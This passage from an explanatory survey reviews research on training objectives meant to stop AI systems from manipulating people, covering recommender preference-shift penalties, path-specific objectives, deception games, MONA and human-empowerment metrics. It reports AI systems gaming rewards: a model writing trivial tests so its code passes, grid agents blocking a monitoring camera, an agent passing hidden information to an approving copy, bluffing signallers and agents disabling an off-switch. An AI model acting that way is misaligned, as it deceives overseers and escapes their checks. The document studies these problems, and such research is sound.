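The total rose from 6.33 to 16.05, partly because the penalised recommender was trained on that total, while the other was trained only on the first column. The comparison shows that training can find a compromise between the three sets of preferences, but not that users are better off. Plots of users' final preferences also look better with the penalty because the preferences stayed closer to the two baselines, but the penalty rewards that closeness too. An independent test would need a measure of the outcome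 that wasn't used in training, such as whether users were glad of the change.

The learned user model worked well for training. The penalised recommender trained on it reached a total of 15.52, almost as high as the one with direct access to the users, and the penalty reduced its engagement by only 14 per cent. The model was less reliable for auditing. It estimated a total of 7.17 for the unpenalised recommender trained on it, but the true figure was 3.36. It also estimated that recommender's engagement under the random-feed preferences at 1.48 instead of −1.83. It still ranked the penalised recommender higher, but a company that relied on its figures would have underestimated how much the unpenalised one had changed users' preferences.

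### Problems with the baselines

When the baseline is the user's initial preferences, the penalty also applies to changes that come from learning and growing up, such as a teenager losing interest in cartoons. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline very crude and say they would not want a system that actively tries to keep preferences static. In later work from 2024, they give the example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would later have come to question them.

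A recommender may have to steer users to keep their preferences from changing. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022), by Dean and Morgenstern, analyses a recommender that is rewarded for keeping users' preferences where they started. Always showing the item closest to a user's initial taste fails when no item matches it exactly, because her taste drifts towards that item. Showing a random mix of items works much better. For instance, if a listener's taste lies between two styles of jazz, playing her both can keep it there.

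A platform's records also begin partway through a person's life, so earlier recommenders may already have shaped the preferences that the penalty treats as original. If they have made someone a conspiracy theorist, the penalty discourages the new recommender from moving that person away from conspiracy theories.

The random feed allows people to change, but it is not neutral either. In the simulation it moved users away from 130°, even though the content was spread evenly around the circle. On a real platform, a random feed would mostly reflect whatever people upload most. If a third of uploads promoted gambling, about a third of the feed would too, and the penalty would treat the tastes that feed produced as natural.

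Carroll and colleagues tested their penalty only on simulated users. A later experiment on the social network X did not test the penalty, but it shows why the choice of baseline matters with real people. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) reports that nearly 5,000 people took part and that switching the other way had no comparable effect. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, explains that users kept following the same accounts after the algorithm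 was off. It adds that the experiment found no effect on which party people said they supported.

A designer could therefore compare a user with how she would be if the algorithm stopped today, or with how she would be if it had never run. On X, the first baseline would make the algorithm seem to do almost no harm to people who already used it. The simulation's penalty uses the second baseline, which is the better choice here but much harder to estimate for someone who has been on a platform for years.

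*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) studied real users by measuring how hard it is for them to move away from an old preference. It applied this measure, called Barrier-to-Exit, to Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. For each category of book, the measure adds up the preferences a user reveals between a period of unusually strong interest and one of unusually weak interest. A larger sum means the user had to do more to signal that their taste had changed. Among the 50,626 users whose tastes had changed in this sense, the barrier grew over the years. The data cannot show that Amazon's recommender caused the growth. The measure also leaves out people who never changed, so it would miss anyone whom a recommender had kept from changing at all.

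### Which version of a person should judge

Under both baselines, the recommender is evaluated using the preferences of an alternative version of the user. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues asked whether any such choice of version works in general. They modelled a person as moving between cognitive states, each with its own reward function, and let the AI system influence the moves. A training objective must then specify which state's reward function applies to each round. They compared eight objectives and found that each could either encourage unwanted influence or forbid too much.

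| Objective | Whose preferences count | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist pays |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Any influence pays if the person ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock people into their early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | It can push people into lives they dislike |
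| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often only inaction is left |
| Myopic reward | The person's at each moment, with later rounds ignored | Clickbait pays |
| Privileged reward | Those the designer declares correct | The designer has to know which are correct |
| ParetoUD | Those of every state the person could reach | Often only inaction is left |

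The 2022 penalty would stop a recommender from showing conspiracy videos to Bob, the invented user from the start. Ten rounds of the videos score 800 by his preferences at the time. His initial preferences and the preferences he would have had without the system both value each round at −100, so each set adds −1,000 and the total is −1,200. The penalty would also stop the recommender from offering him the language course that he would come to love.

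The penalty can also encourage influence that engagement alone would not. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet but does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but once he is a poet he dislikes the life and values each round of it at −10. Without the assistant he would have kept wanting to be a poet, so his initial and natural preferences both favour motivating him. Suppose each values a round of the poet's life at 10 (a made-up figure), and doing nothing is worth 0. Adding these two values to Derek's own −10 gives 10, which is more than 0, so the penalised objective favours keeping him in a life he dislikes.

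Making the system short-sighted doesn't solve the problem either. In the 2022 simulation, the short-sighted recommender shifted users in the same direction as the long-term one, though less strongly. Clickbait also raises engagement now and reduces trust later, so only a system that looks ahead has an incentive to avoid it. But looking further ahead brings other dangers. Carroll and colleagues consider a simplified case in which a person has two possible states and cannot return from the second to the first. They prove that a system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will move the person to the second state if that state yields a higher long-run average reward than the system can get by leaving the person in the first.

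Their own proposal, ParetoUD, requires influence to be "unambiguously desirable". A policy π qualifies only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every state θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward according to the preferences in state θ. From the policies that qualify, the designer picks one that cannot be improved for one state without making it worse for another. This gives every version of the person a veto. The original Bob vetoes the conspiracy videos, but he also vetoes the language course. Doing nothing always qualifies, and when the versions disagree sharply it may be the only policy that does.

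These invented examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. They also assume that the designer knows every reward function and can define inaction. Carroll and colleagues think the first assumption strengthens their case, because the conflict remains even with perfect knowledge of what people want. They are still cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. The argument is a reason not to use a single formula for every product, but it doesn't rule out a penalty in a narrow setting where people broadly agree on which changes are harmful.

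### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, replied to the 2022 penalty. They find penalising the wrong kind of preference shift promising but say that the execution is lacking, because some people welcome the shifts that a recommender causes. They make the same complaint about designs that remove the incentive to shift preferences instead of penalising the shift. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. A recommender that gradually got him to like them would move him away from his initial preferences, and probably from those he would have had with a random feed, but he would want that change.

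Ashton and Franklin distinguish welcome from unwelcome changes by a person's meta-preferences, which are her preferences about her own preferences. A recommender that could predict how an item would change someone could ask for consent first, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. The answers would also provide the independent verdict that the simulation lacked. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might respond by changing people's meta-preferences, and that nobody knows how easy this would be.

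In 2023, Carroll and colleagues similarly named questions about meta-preferences as a promising way to base the idea of manipulation on what users say they want. The 2024 paper lists as a limitation that its reward functions cannot directly express a preference about changing from one state to another.

Some preference changes are easier to judge because they come from learning. If a woman gives up a diet after discovering that it doesn't work, an assistant can treat her new preference as a better-informed version of the old one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that this approach doesn't work when someone's values change through drift, choice or a transforming experience, because the new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old. To avoid only the bad changes, an assistant therefore needs another way to decide which changes are legitimate.

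Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, and propose to maximise a person's estimated well-being within limits on how the system may change her. One limit caps the total conflict over time between layers of her preferences, such as immediate wants, practical goals and lasting values. Another requires that the person, judging by her final preferences, does not reject what has happened to her.

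Alice, whose assistant soothes her health worries instead of holding her to her diet, is a hard case for both limits, because her cravings no longer conflict with her values and she ends up approving. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and on the distortion of beliefs, and those would have to prevent this kind of influence. They offer their proposal as a sketch, without an experiment. A system that followed it would have to infer the preferences and beliefs it was supposed to protect.

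## An agent with no incentive to act through people

A penalty is meant to outweigh a system's incentive to influence people, but it leaves that incentive in place. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing the incentive. The agent gets no credit for any gain that comes through a change in the person. If making a user angry brings more clicks, the extra clicks don't count towards the score, so training doesn't reward making her angry.

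They designed the method for what they call "delicate" states, parts of the world that are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are an example. A designer may be unable to rank them, or may think it wrong to try, and someone who sets out to change them can do damage. The category also includes things the designer could rank but shouldn't reward. For instance, a trading program that tried to move the market price in a desired direction might be breaking the law.

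### Finding the incentive in a diagram

A causal influence diagram, the graph that links a system's decisions to its reward, shows where a gain of this kind could come from. Each arrow marks a direct effect. In a recommender's diagram, one arrow runs from the posts it shows to the user's clicks, another from the posts to her opinions, and a third from her opinions to her clicks.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) say that an agent has an "instrumental control incentive" over a part of the world if, roughly, it can affect its reward through that part. They prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that part, to the reward. The user's opinions after she has seen the posts lie on such a path. Her original opinions also affect her clicks, but the recommender can't change them, so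 it has no such incentive over them. The diagram shows where an incentive can exist, but not how strong it is.

Everitt and colleagues remove the incentive by changing the reward. Their recommender is rewarded for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. It can still increase its reward by finding posts she likes, but no longer by changing her opinions.

A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), a critique of this design, gives an example of the design's effect. A site suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves if she doesn't click the next one. She has a 50 per cent chance of clicking each cat post. She has only a 40 per cent chance of clicking the first panda post, but if she clicks it, she becomes so fond of pandas that she clicks all the others. Five cat posts therefore bring an average of 0.97 clicks, and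 five panda posts bring 2. The design scores posts by her original opinions, which give each panda post a 40 per cent chance, so the panda posts score only 0.66 and the recommender chooses cats.

The predictions have to describe the user as she was before the recommender influenced her. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the prediction model on posts that users saw individually, so that its predictions don't reflect the effects of earlier posts. The same commenter warns that this would leave much less data to learn from and could make the recommendations much worse.

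### Scoring an action with the person held fixed

Farquhar and colleagues extend the idea to agents that make many decisions in a row. The calculation has four steps:

1. The designer names the delicate state Z, such as the user's preferences.
2. She chooses a default action ā and forecasts how Z would develop if the agent took it.
3. She simulates a candidate action a, but gives Z the forecast values throughout.
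4. The total reward in this altered simulation becomes the score for a.

If U is the total reward and Z_a is what would really happen to the delicate state after action a, the two objectives are

ordinary score = U(a, Z_a)

path-specific score = U(a, Z_ā)

Everything outside Z responds to the action as usual. A recommender can still be rewarded for making users more loyal through good service, unless the designer has classified loyalty as delicate.

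Farquhar and colleagues prefer to make the forecast by simulating a policy that the designer trusts. She can also use a rule for how the state normally changes, or assume that it stays as it is now. In each case, the forecast must not depend on the action she is scoring, or the agent could gain by influencing the forecast.

The same calculation covers some older proposals. *Agent Incentives* uses a model of the user's original opinions, which keeps the delicate state fixed. *Human Control* (2023) describes another case, in which an agent prepares for a possible shutdown instruction but ignores its own influence on whether the instruction comes, so it has no incentive to talk its operators out of shutting it down.

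### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1, because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short path gives a reward of 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks it. Walking towards the person achieves nothing. Pushing the person into the river gives no reward in itself but clears the way.

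| Plan | Ordinary reward | Reward if pushing costs 11 | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Push the person, then take the short path | 10 | −1 | 0 |

An ordinary agent pushes the person and scores 10. A penalty of 11 for pushing would reduce that to −1 and make the long path better, but the designer has to know in advance to penalise pushing. The path-specific agent needs no such penalty. The designer calculates its score as if the person were still standing on the path whatever the agent does, so a push followed by the short path scores 0. The agent therefore takes the long path, which scores 1.

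If the person slips and falls into the river, the agent will use the short path. The person is now in the river whatever the agent does, so they are also there in the forecast, and the short path scores 10. To test this, the researchers made an agent act at random 10 per cent of the time, so that it sometimes pushed the person by mistake and then took the short path. It earned an average of 1.43 in ordinary reward, or 0.9 after subtracting 11 for each push. An agent that refused to use the short path after a mistake would have received the same penalties without earning the 10.

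Farquhar and colleagues say that this flexibility is often what we want. Taking a detour wouldn't help the person in the river, and the agent gains nothing by keeping them there. But it also has no incentive to pull them out. Even if the designer added a reward for a rescue, the agent would get no credit for it, because the score holds the person's position fixed. For the same reason, it would have no incentive to walk carefully past someone standing near the edge. The designer would need another safeguard for both cases.

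A recommender would treat Bob, the invented user who can become a conspiracy theorist, in the same way. Ten rounds of conspiracy videos score −1,000 by his original preferences, so the recommender doesn't show them to him. If a friend converts him first, and the forecast assumes that his new preferences will last, the same ten rounds score 1,000 and the recommender shows him the videos. A shop also caters to the tastes its customers arrive with, but this behaviour won't satisfy a designer who wants to protect people from conspiracy theories whatever their source.

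### How this differs from a penalty

In the same notation, the general penalty formula becomes

penalised score = U(a, Z_a) − λ · d(Z_a, Z_ā)

where d is again the distance from the baseline. What really happens to the person, Z_a, appears twice in this score and not at all in the path-specific one. A penalised agent can therefore still gain by influencing people, either because the reward exceeds the penalty or because the influence reduces the penalty. The path-specific agent can't gain in either way, and the designer doesn't have to choose a weight λ.

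In a post on causal models of AI incentives, Ward, Everitt and colleagues describe the penalised system as trying not to influence the user, and the path-specific one as not trying to influence her. Suppose a cookery video gives a user an unexpected interest in farming. A penalised recommender may have an incentive to steer her away from farming to return her to the baseline. A path-specific recommender has no incentive to encourage or suppress the interest.

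The penalty on preference shifts would not quite become path-specific if it put all the weight on users' initial preferences. Users' current preferences would still determine which items they picked, so the recommender could gain by keeping those preferences from changing. A path-specific score would also have to simulate the picks.

The path-specific score also doesn't penalise influence. Suppose a user's original self would click two sets of posts equally often, but the first set leaves her as she is and the second makes her hate her neighbours. A penalty that detects the change would lower the second set's score. The path-specific score is the same for both, so training could produce a recommender that shows either.

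### What the designer has to know

The designer must name everything delicate in advance, and a list of people's beliefs and decisions may not be enough. Suppose a system works for the colleague who is competing with Maria for a promotion. If its score uses the decision she would have made without its influence, it gains nothing by threatening her. It could still gain by deleting her application, because that doesn't work by changing her decision. The designer would have to treat the application as delicate too.

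She also has to draw a correct diagram and at least partly observe the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that observing it is hard when the state is someone's beliefs. They regard choosing what counts as delicate as a complicated ethical decision.

Experiments can't usually measure the path-specific score. Suppose a good recommendation makes a user more loyal, so she visits more often. The score should count the extra clicks those visits bring, but exclude the effect of the visits on her tastes. Measuring this directly would require a user who visits more often but whose tastes develop as if she didn't, and no experiment can produce such a user. An experiment can measure the effect over a single step, but over several steps the designer has to rely on a simulation and its assumptions. Ward and colleagues point to the user model from the study of preference shifts as a possible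 starting point, though it still has to be scaled up from a toy environment to real systems.

Armstrong and Gorman show how a simulation can go wrong when a delicate state changes together with something else. They criticise the design in Carey, Langlois and colleagues' *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), which scores predicted clicks as if the user's opinions hadn't changed. They imagine a mobile game that earns money by selling weapons. The game matches a new player against a stronger opponent who carries either a sword or an expensive mace. The weapons are equally useful, and the player knows this at first. If he loses to the mace, he comes to overrate it and also learns how to use one.

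The designer treats the player's ranking of the weapons as delicate and scores each match as if the ranking hadn't changed. In the data, however, players who overrate the mace are always the ones who have learned how to use it. A model can therefore attribute their purchases to either the ranking or the knowledge and fit the data equally well. Suppose the sword costs 5 and the mace 20. If the model attributes the purchase to the ranking, holding the ranking fixed reduces the score for the mace match from 20 to 5, and the method works. If it attributes the purchase to the knowledge, the score stays at 20 and the game keeps manipulating new players.

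In the discussion below the critique, the researchers who had defined the incentive agreed that removing it doesn't make a person safe from influence. They had added "instrumental" to its name to distinguish deliberate control from side effects. Armstrong replied that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the player on purpose. The designer could also hold the player's knowledge fixed, as the commenter with the panda example suggests. But each additional thing she holds fixed makes the agent less able to do its job, until she might as well choose opponents at random.

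### Harm that nobody aims at

An agent with no incentive to influence people will still influence them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate state to be "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed the right way in the right places but withstands fumbling, or even being used as a mallet.

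They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while others push them in many directions. The experiment on X gives some reason for doubt, since an algorithmic feed shifted users' political opinions, but it can't show whether a feed with no incentive to shift them would have done the same. Stability is also hard to prove, because a single bad outcome would refute it however many good ones came before.

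The researchers' recommender simulation, taken from earlier work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, was unstable. It has ten types of user, ten types of article, and a population of recommenders that learn to predict what users will click. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and all users become more interested in the topics they see. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replace the least successful. This selection favours recommenders that attract predictable users and make their tastes even more predictable.

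Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as acceptable to influence. They then tested three changes to the score that decides which recommenders get copied. The first calculated the score as if users still had their initial preferences. The second used the preferences that random recommendations would have produced, and the third assumed that each user came to like her favourite topic slightly more at every step. Over 2,000 steps, all three slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and loyalty changed about as much as before. The version based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others.

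None of them stopped users' preferences from drifting. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, because users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Accurate recommendations changed them faster by repeatedly showing people the same topics. In this simulation, an accurate recommender therefore narrows its users' tastes even with no incentive to do so. Ward and colleagues also concede that path-specific objectives do not help with echo chambers. They suggest combining these objectives with other methods, but adding an impact penalty would bring back some of the bad incentives.

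Farquhar and colleagues consider a worse case, in which the content that most interests a user happens to radicalise her. The method would select this content because it scores well by her original preferences. Researchers disagree about whether to call this an incentive. Under the causal definition, the radicalisation is a side effect, because changing the user is not a means to the reward. Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an objective creates an incentive for influence whenever successful optimisation leads to it, whether or not the agent is "intentionally" pursuing it. Their definition is more useful for protecting the user, because she is radicalised whether or not changing her was a means to the reward.

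### Deception in two small games

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, applied a path-specific objective to deception. They use a definition from earlier work by Ward and others, under which one agent deceives another about a claim if three conditions hold:

1. The first agent intentionally causes the second agent's decision.
2. The second agent believes the claim, and it is false.
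3. The first agent does not believe it.

Belief and intention both have to be visible in an agent's behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would act differently if it observed that the claim was false. It intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another, so the other policy would be just as good if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention from an instrumental control incentive, which concerns what would benefit an optimal policy. Both require the outcome to be instrumental to the agent's utility, so cutting the path from the outcome to the reward removes both.

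In the first game, a signaller is strong with 90 per cent probability and otherwise weak. It defends or retreats, and a second player watches and decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding an attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. The second player wants to attack only a weak signaller.

If the second player attacks whenever it sees a retreat, honest play earns the signaller 3 when it is strong and 1 when it is weak, an average of 2.8. Always defending earns 3 and 2, an average of 2.9, so an ordinary agent learns to bluff. The path-specific objective removes the link from the signaller's action to the second player's decision during training. The signaller's action then affects only the reward of 1 it gets for choosing the action that suits its type, so it learns to retreat when weak.

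The second game shows a drawback of cutting that link. One agent sees a number from 0 to 2 and reports a number to another agent, which bets on the true one. The reporter usually gains when the bet is right, but in 10 per cent of rounds it gains more from a particular wrong bet. The reporter can earn anything only by influencing the bet, so under the path-specific objective every policy scores the same and the reporter learns nothing. Sahbane and colleagues note that the method also prevents an agent from learning to persuade, teach or coordinate with someone.

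They compared it with a "shield", which starts from a policy known to be safe and accepts a better one only if it passes a check for deception. The shield found the best honest policy in both games. But the task was easy, because each game has one round and the other player never changes its policy. The check also goes through every possible situation, which may be impossible in a realistic setting.

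The shield and the path-specific objective would also treat threats differently. A threat that the agent will carry out need not give anyone a false belief, so the shield, which checks for deception, would allow it. The path-specific objective cuts the path through the other agent's decision, which removes the incentive to threaten and also the incentive to give good advice.

### A related method for language models

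*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea, though without holding a delicate state fixed, and reports tests on language models. It trains each step of a task on an immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful that step will be later. What happens later doesn't affect the step's score, so the agent can't gain by setting something up now to exploit afterwards.

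In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. Its code passed those tests but did badly on better ones that the researchers had kept hidden. A model trained with MONA on the same feedback earned less reward in training, but its code did better on the hidden tests.

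A second experiment used a simple simulated grid where an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and then collected the reward for both boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended.

With this method, an agent can't learn a good long-term strategy if the overseer doesn't recognise its value. In January 2025 the researchers did not recommend the method for the systems of the time. The overseer also has to judge the plan rather than its results. In a task about loan applications, the researchers instead based the approval on what a frozen copy of the model did next, and the agent learned to pass hidden information to the copy.

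None of these experiments measured influence on a person, but by the same logic, MONA should remove the incentive to win a user's trust in one conversation to exploit it in the next. It still leaves an incentive to manipulate whoever approves the current step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say that MONA cannot solve sycophancy, because a flattering reply can earn approval immediately.

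## An agent rewarded for keeping people's options open

A path-specific objective gives an agent no incentive to pull a person out of the river. Some other objectives do, because they score what people are able to do. Coercion usually lowers that score. A prisoner can't leave, and after Maria's colleague threatened to publish her medical records, she could no longer both apply for the promotion and keep the records private. An objective that scores people's options might therefore discourage coercion without a list of every form it can take.

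### Side effects and other people's prospects

The idea has roots in work on accidental damage. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed "attainable utility preservation", which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue goals other than its task:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

score(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Here s is the current state, a is an action, ∅ means doing nothing, and R is the task reward. Qᵢ is the total reward the agent could expect if it pursued the i-th extra goal from then on. The scale is usually the sum of these values after doing nothing. Suppose there are two extra goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing, so the scale is 20. Breaking a vase reduces the first to 0 and leaves the second unchanged, so the penalty is 10 and the agent loses 10λ/20 = 0.5λ.

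The extra goals can be arbitrary. In gridworlds (small simulated worlds made of square cells), five randomly generated goals were enough to make the agent cautious, because damage that spoils one goal tends to spoil others. The formula also penalises gains in ability. Otherwise, an agent facing shutdown could disable its off-switch and keep abilities it was about to lose, without penalty. The simplest version still disabled the switch, because a comparison over one step misses most of a delayed effect. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on this penalty and adjusts λ during operation to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

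These penalties protect the agent's own abilities, which may hardly change if the agent locks someone in a room it never needs to enter. Rewarding an agent for increasing its own options could be worse. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to maximise their own "empowerment", meaning their capacity to control their surroundings. They report that this leads to gathering resources, modifying the environment and surviving.

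Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, reward an agent for the prospects it leaves to others. When it finishes its task in state s′, its reward for the last step is

α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

where r₁ is its own reward, γ discounts the future, each V is one hypothesis about how well others can do from s′ onwards, and P(V) is the probability of that hypothesis. The researchers call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". At α₂ = 0 the agent ignores everyone else, and at α₁ = 0 it ignores its own reward.

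A second version counts only losses, by replacing V(s′) with V(s₀), the prospects at the start, whenever V(s₀) is smaller. If a worker's prospects start at 10 and fall to 4 because the agent takes a tool she needs, the agent loses 6α₂ before discounting. If the agent raises her prospects to 15, it gains nothing. A third version counts only the worst-off person, so a benefit to someone better off can't make up for harm to that person. Each version requires probabilities for how other people value the outcome, which a designer may not have.

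### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid guessing what a person wants. They ask how many different things she could achieve if she wanted them. Their AI agent, which they call a robot, gets no reward for any task, only for human power. The calculation for one person has four steps:

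1. The designer lists her possible goals. A goal is a set of states she might want to bring about, such as being in the garden.
2. A model predicts how she would act if she had each goal, through a mixture of habit and imperfect reasoning.
3. From this, the robot calculates the probability V(g) that she would reach goal g, given its own behaviour and other people's.
4. It combines the probabilities into her power, measured in bits:

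W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

If she can choose between two goals and is certain to reach whichever she picks, W is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. With eight such goals, W is 3 bits. Setting ζ above 1 favours reliability. At ζ = 2, a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits, which is less than the 1 bit for two certain goals despite the larger number of outcomes.

The calculation allows for human error, and a person makes more mistakes when she has more options to choose from. The robot would therefore limit the number it offers to about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably she picks the option she wants. At ζ = 2, that is about 6 options for β = 2 and 19 for β = 3. A robot that maximised the older, information-based measure of a person's empowerment would offer as many options as possible.

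The model in the second step also assumes that the person expects the robot to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption for its effect on the robot rather than its realism. Suppose the robot can do either of two tasks, and the person has two buttons. If the buttons have no labels, she presses one at random and gets what she wants half the time, so W is log₂(0.25 + 0.25) = −1. If the robot commits to a different task for each button and she makes no mistakes, W rises to 1. So the objective rewards the robot for making its behaviour predictable.

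### Several people and later times

An assistant that gives one person more options can leave someone else with fewer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) generated 110 gridworld layouts with a user and a bystander. In 106 of them, an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's. Rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment increased the bystander's in 52 per cent of those layouts and had no significant effect in the rest.

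Heitzig and Potham give more weight to people with little power. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised version of their objective from axioms, such as that transferring power from a stronger person to a weaker one should raise the total. If I is one person's power, now with a discount for goals that take longer to reach, the power of everyone at one moment is

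P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I)

where the sum runs over people and ξ sets the aversion to inequality. At ξ = 1, a person with n certain options contributes 1/n to the sum, and the robot tries to keep the sum small. Two people with two options each contribute 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the robot takes one option from the first person, she contributes 1 by herself, so nothing it gives the second person can make up for the loss.

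This protection weakens as the number of people grows. Three people with two options each together contribute 1.5 to the sum. If the robot leaves one of them a single option and gives the other two a thousand each, the sum falls to 1.002, so the robot prefers that outcome. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to k other people cannot outweigh the loss of one person's last choice if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. To protect one person against gains to a million others, ξ would have to be about 20. The formula also lets the robot take an option from someone who has many and compensate by giving more to others, so it does not forbid coercion outright.

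The long-term objective then combines the values of P over time:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ · 2^(−η·P))^ρ]

The inner sum runs over future moments t, γ discounts later ones, and E averages over possible futures. The parameters η and ρ make the robot averse to unevenness over time and to uncertainty. For one person with ξ = η = 1 and no discounting, two options today and two tomorrow contribute 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, while four today and one tomorrow contribute 1/4 + 1 = 1.25. The robot prefers the first plan because its total is lower, even though both plans add up to 2 bits.

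Maximisation is "soft" because the robot usually picks the best action but sometimes picks another. The probability of an action is proportional to its expected loss raised to the power −β_r, where the loss is 2^(−L) in the 2026 version. At β_r = 5, the value in the 2025 experiment, an action with twice the loss of the alternative has a probability of about 3 per cent. Heitzig and Potham want this softness because their measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and full maximisation might push those aspects into very undesirable states. But softness also means that the robot sometimes does something harmful. In one of their invented cases, there is a small probability that it flips a switch that destroys the world. They suggest having the robot plan as if it will make more mistakes than it does.

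The 2025 experiment placed a robot and one person in a gridworld where a locked door blocked the person's way to a goal cell. The robot did not know which cell the person wanted to reach, so it counted every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The result shows that the objective can produce useful help without a model of what the person wants. It provides little evidence about coercion, because the robot could affect her only through the key, the door and its own position, and there was nobody else whose options it could trade against hers. The 2026 paper reports no experiment and leaves empirical tests to a companion paper.

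### A person with two doors

Neither paper analyses a threat, but an invented example shows how their measure could treat one. Ana is in a hall with one door to the garden and another to the street, and she might want to go through either. An AI system that runs the house could lock the garden door, threaten to fine her for using it, or falsely tell her that it opens onto a cupboard.

A simple measure counts the places she can physically reach. She can reach two at first, which gives 1 bit. Locking the door leaves one, which gives 0 bits. The threat and the lie leave both doors open, so the count stays at two.

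The measure can account for costs if the goals include them. Suppose a goal specifies both where Ana ends up and whether she still has her money. She could always give the money away, so she starts with four reachable goals, or 2 bits. The fine rules out being in the garden with her money, which leaves three goals, or 1.58 bits. The lie still doesn't change the number of goals she can reach.

Her beliefs affect the calculation because it uses a prediction of what she would do. Suppose that after the lie, she finds the garden by chance half the time when she wants to go there. Her power is then log₂(0.5² + 1²) = 0.32 bits. If the threat makes her use the garden door only one time in five when she wants to go to the garden, her power is log₂(0.2² + 1²) = 0.06 bits.

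| What the system does | Places she can reach | Places and money | Places she would reach, given her beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Locks the garden door | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Threatens a fine | 1 bit | 1.58 bits | 0.06 bits |
| Lies about the garden door | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0.32 bits |

The score in the last column changes with all three actions, but only if the model of Ana is good enough. In the 2025 model, only the goal guides the reasoned part of her behaviour. If the goal is just to be in the garden, the model predicts that she will ignore the fine, and the threat scores the same as doing nothing. The 2026 version allows any model of how people respond to what the robot has done. That model could include her fear of the fine, but somebody still has to build it.

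Like the score based on what Maria expects to lose, the last column penalises honest warnings. If the landlord had already imposed the fine and the system truthfully told Ana about it, her measured power would still fall to 0.06 bits. The column that includes money does not penalise this warning, because the fine had already removed the option.

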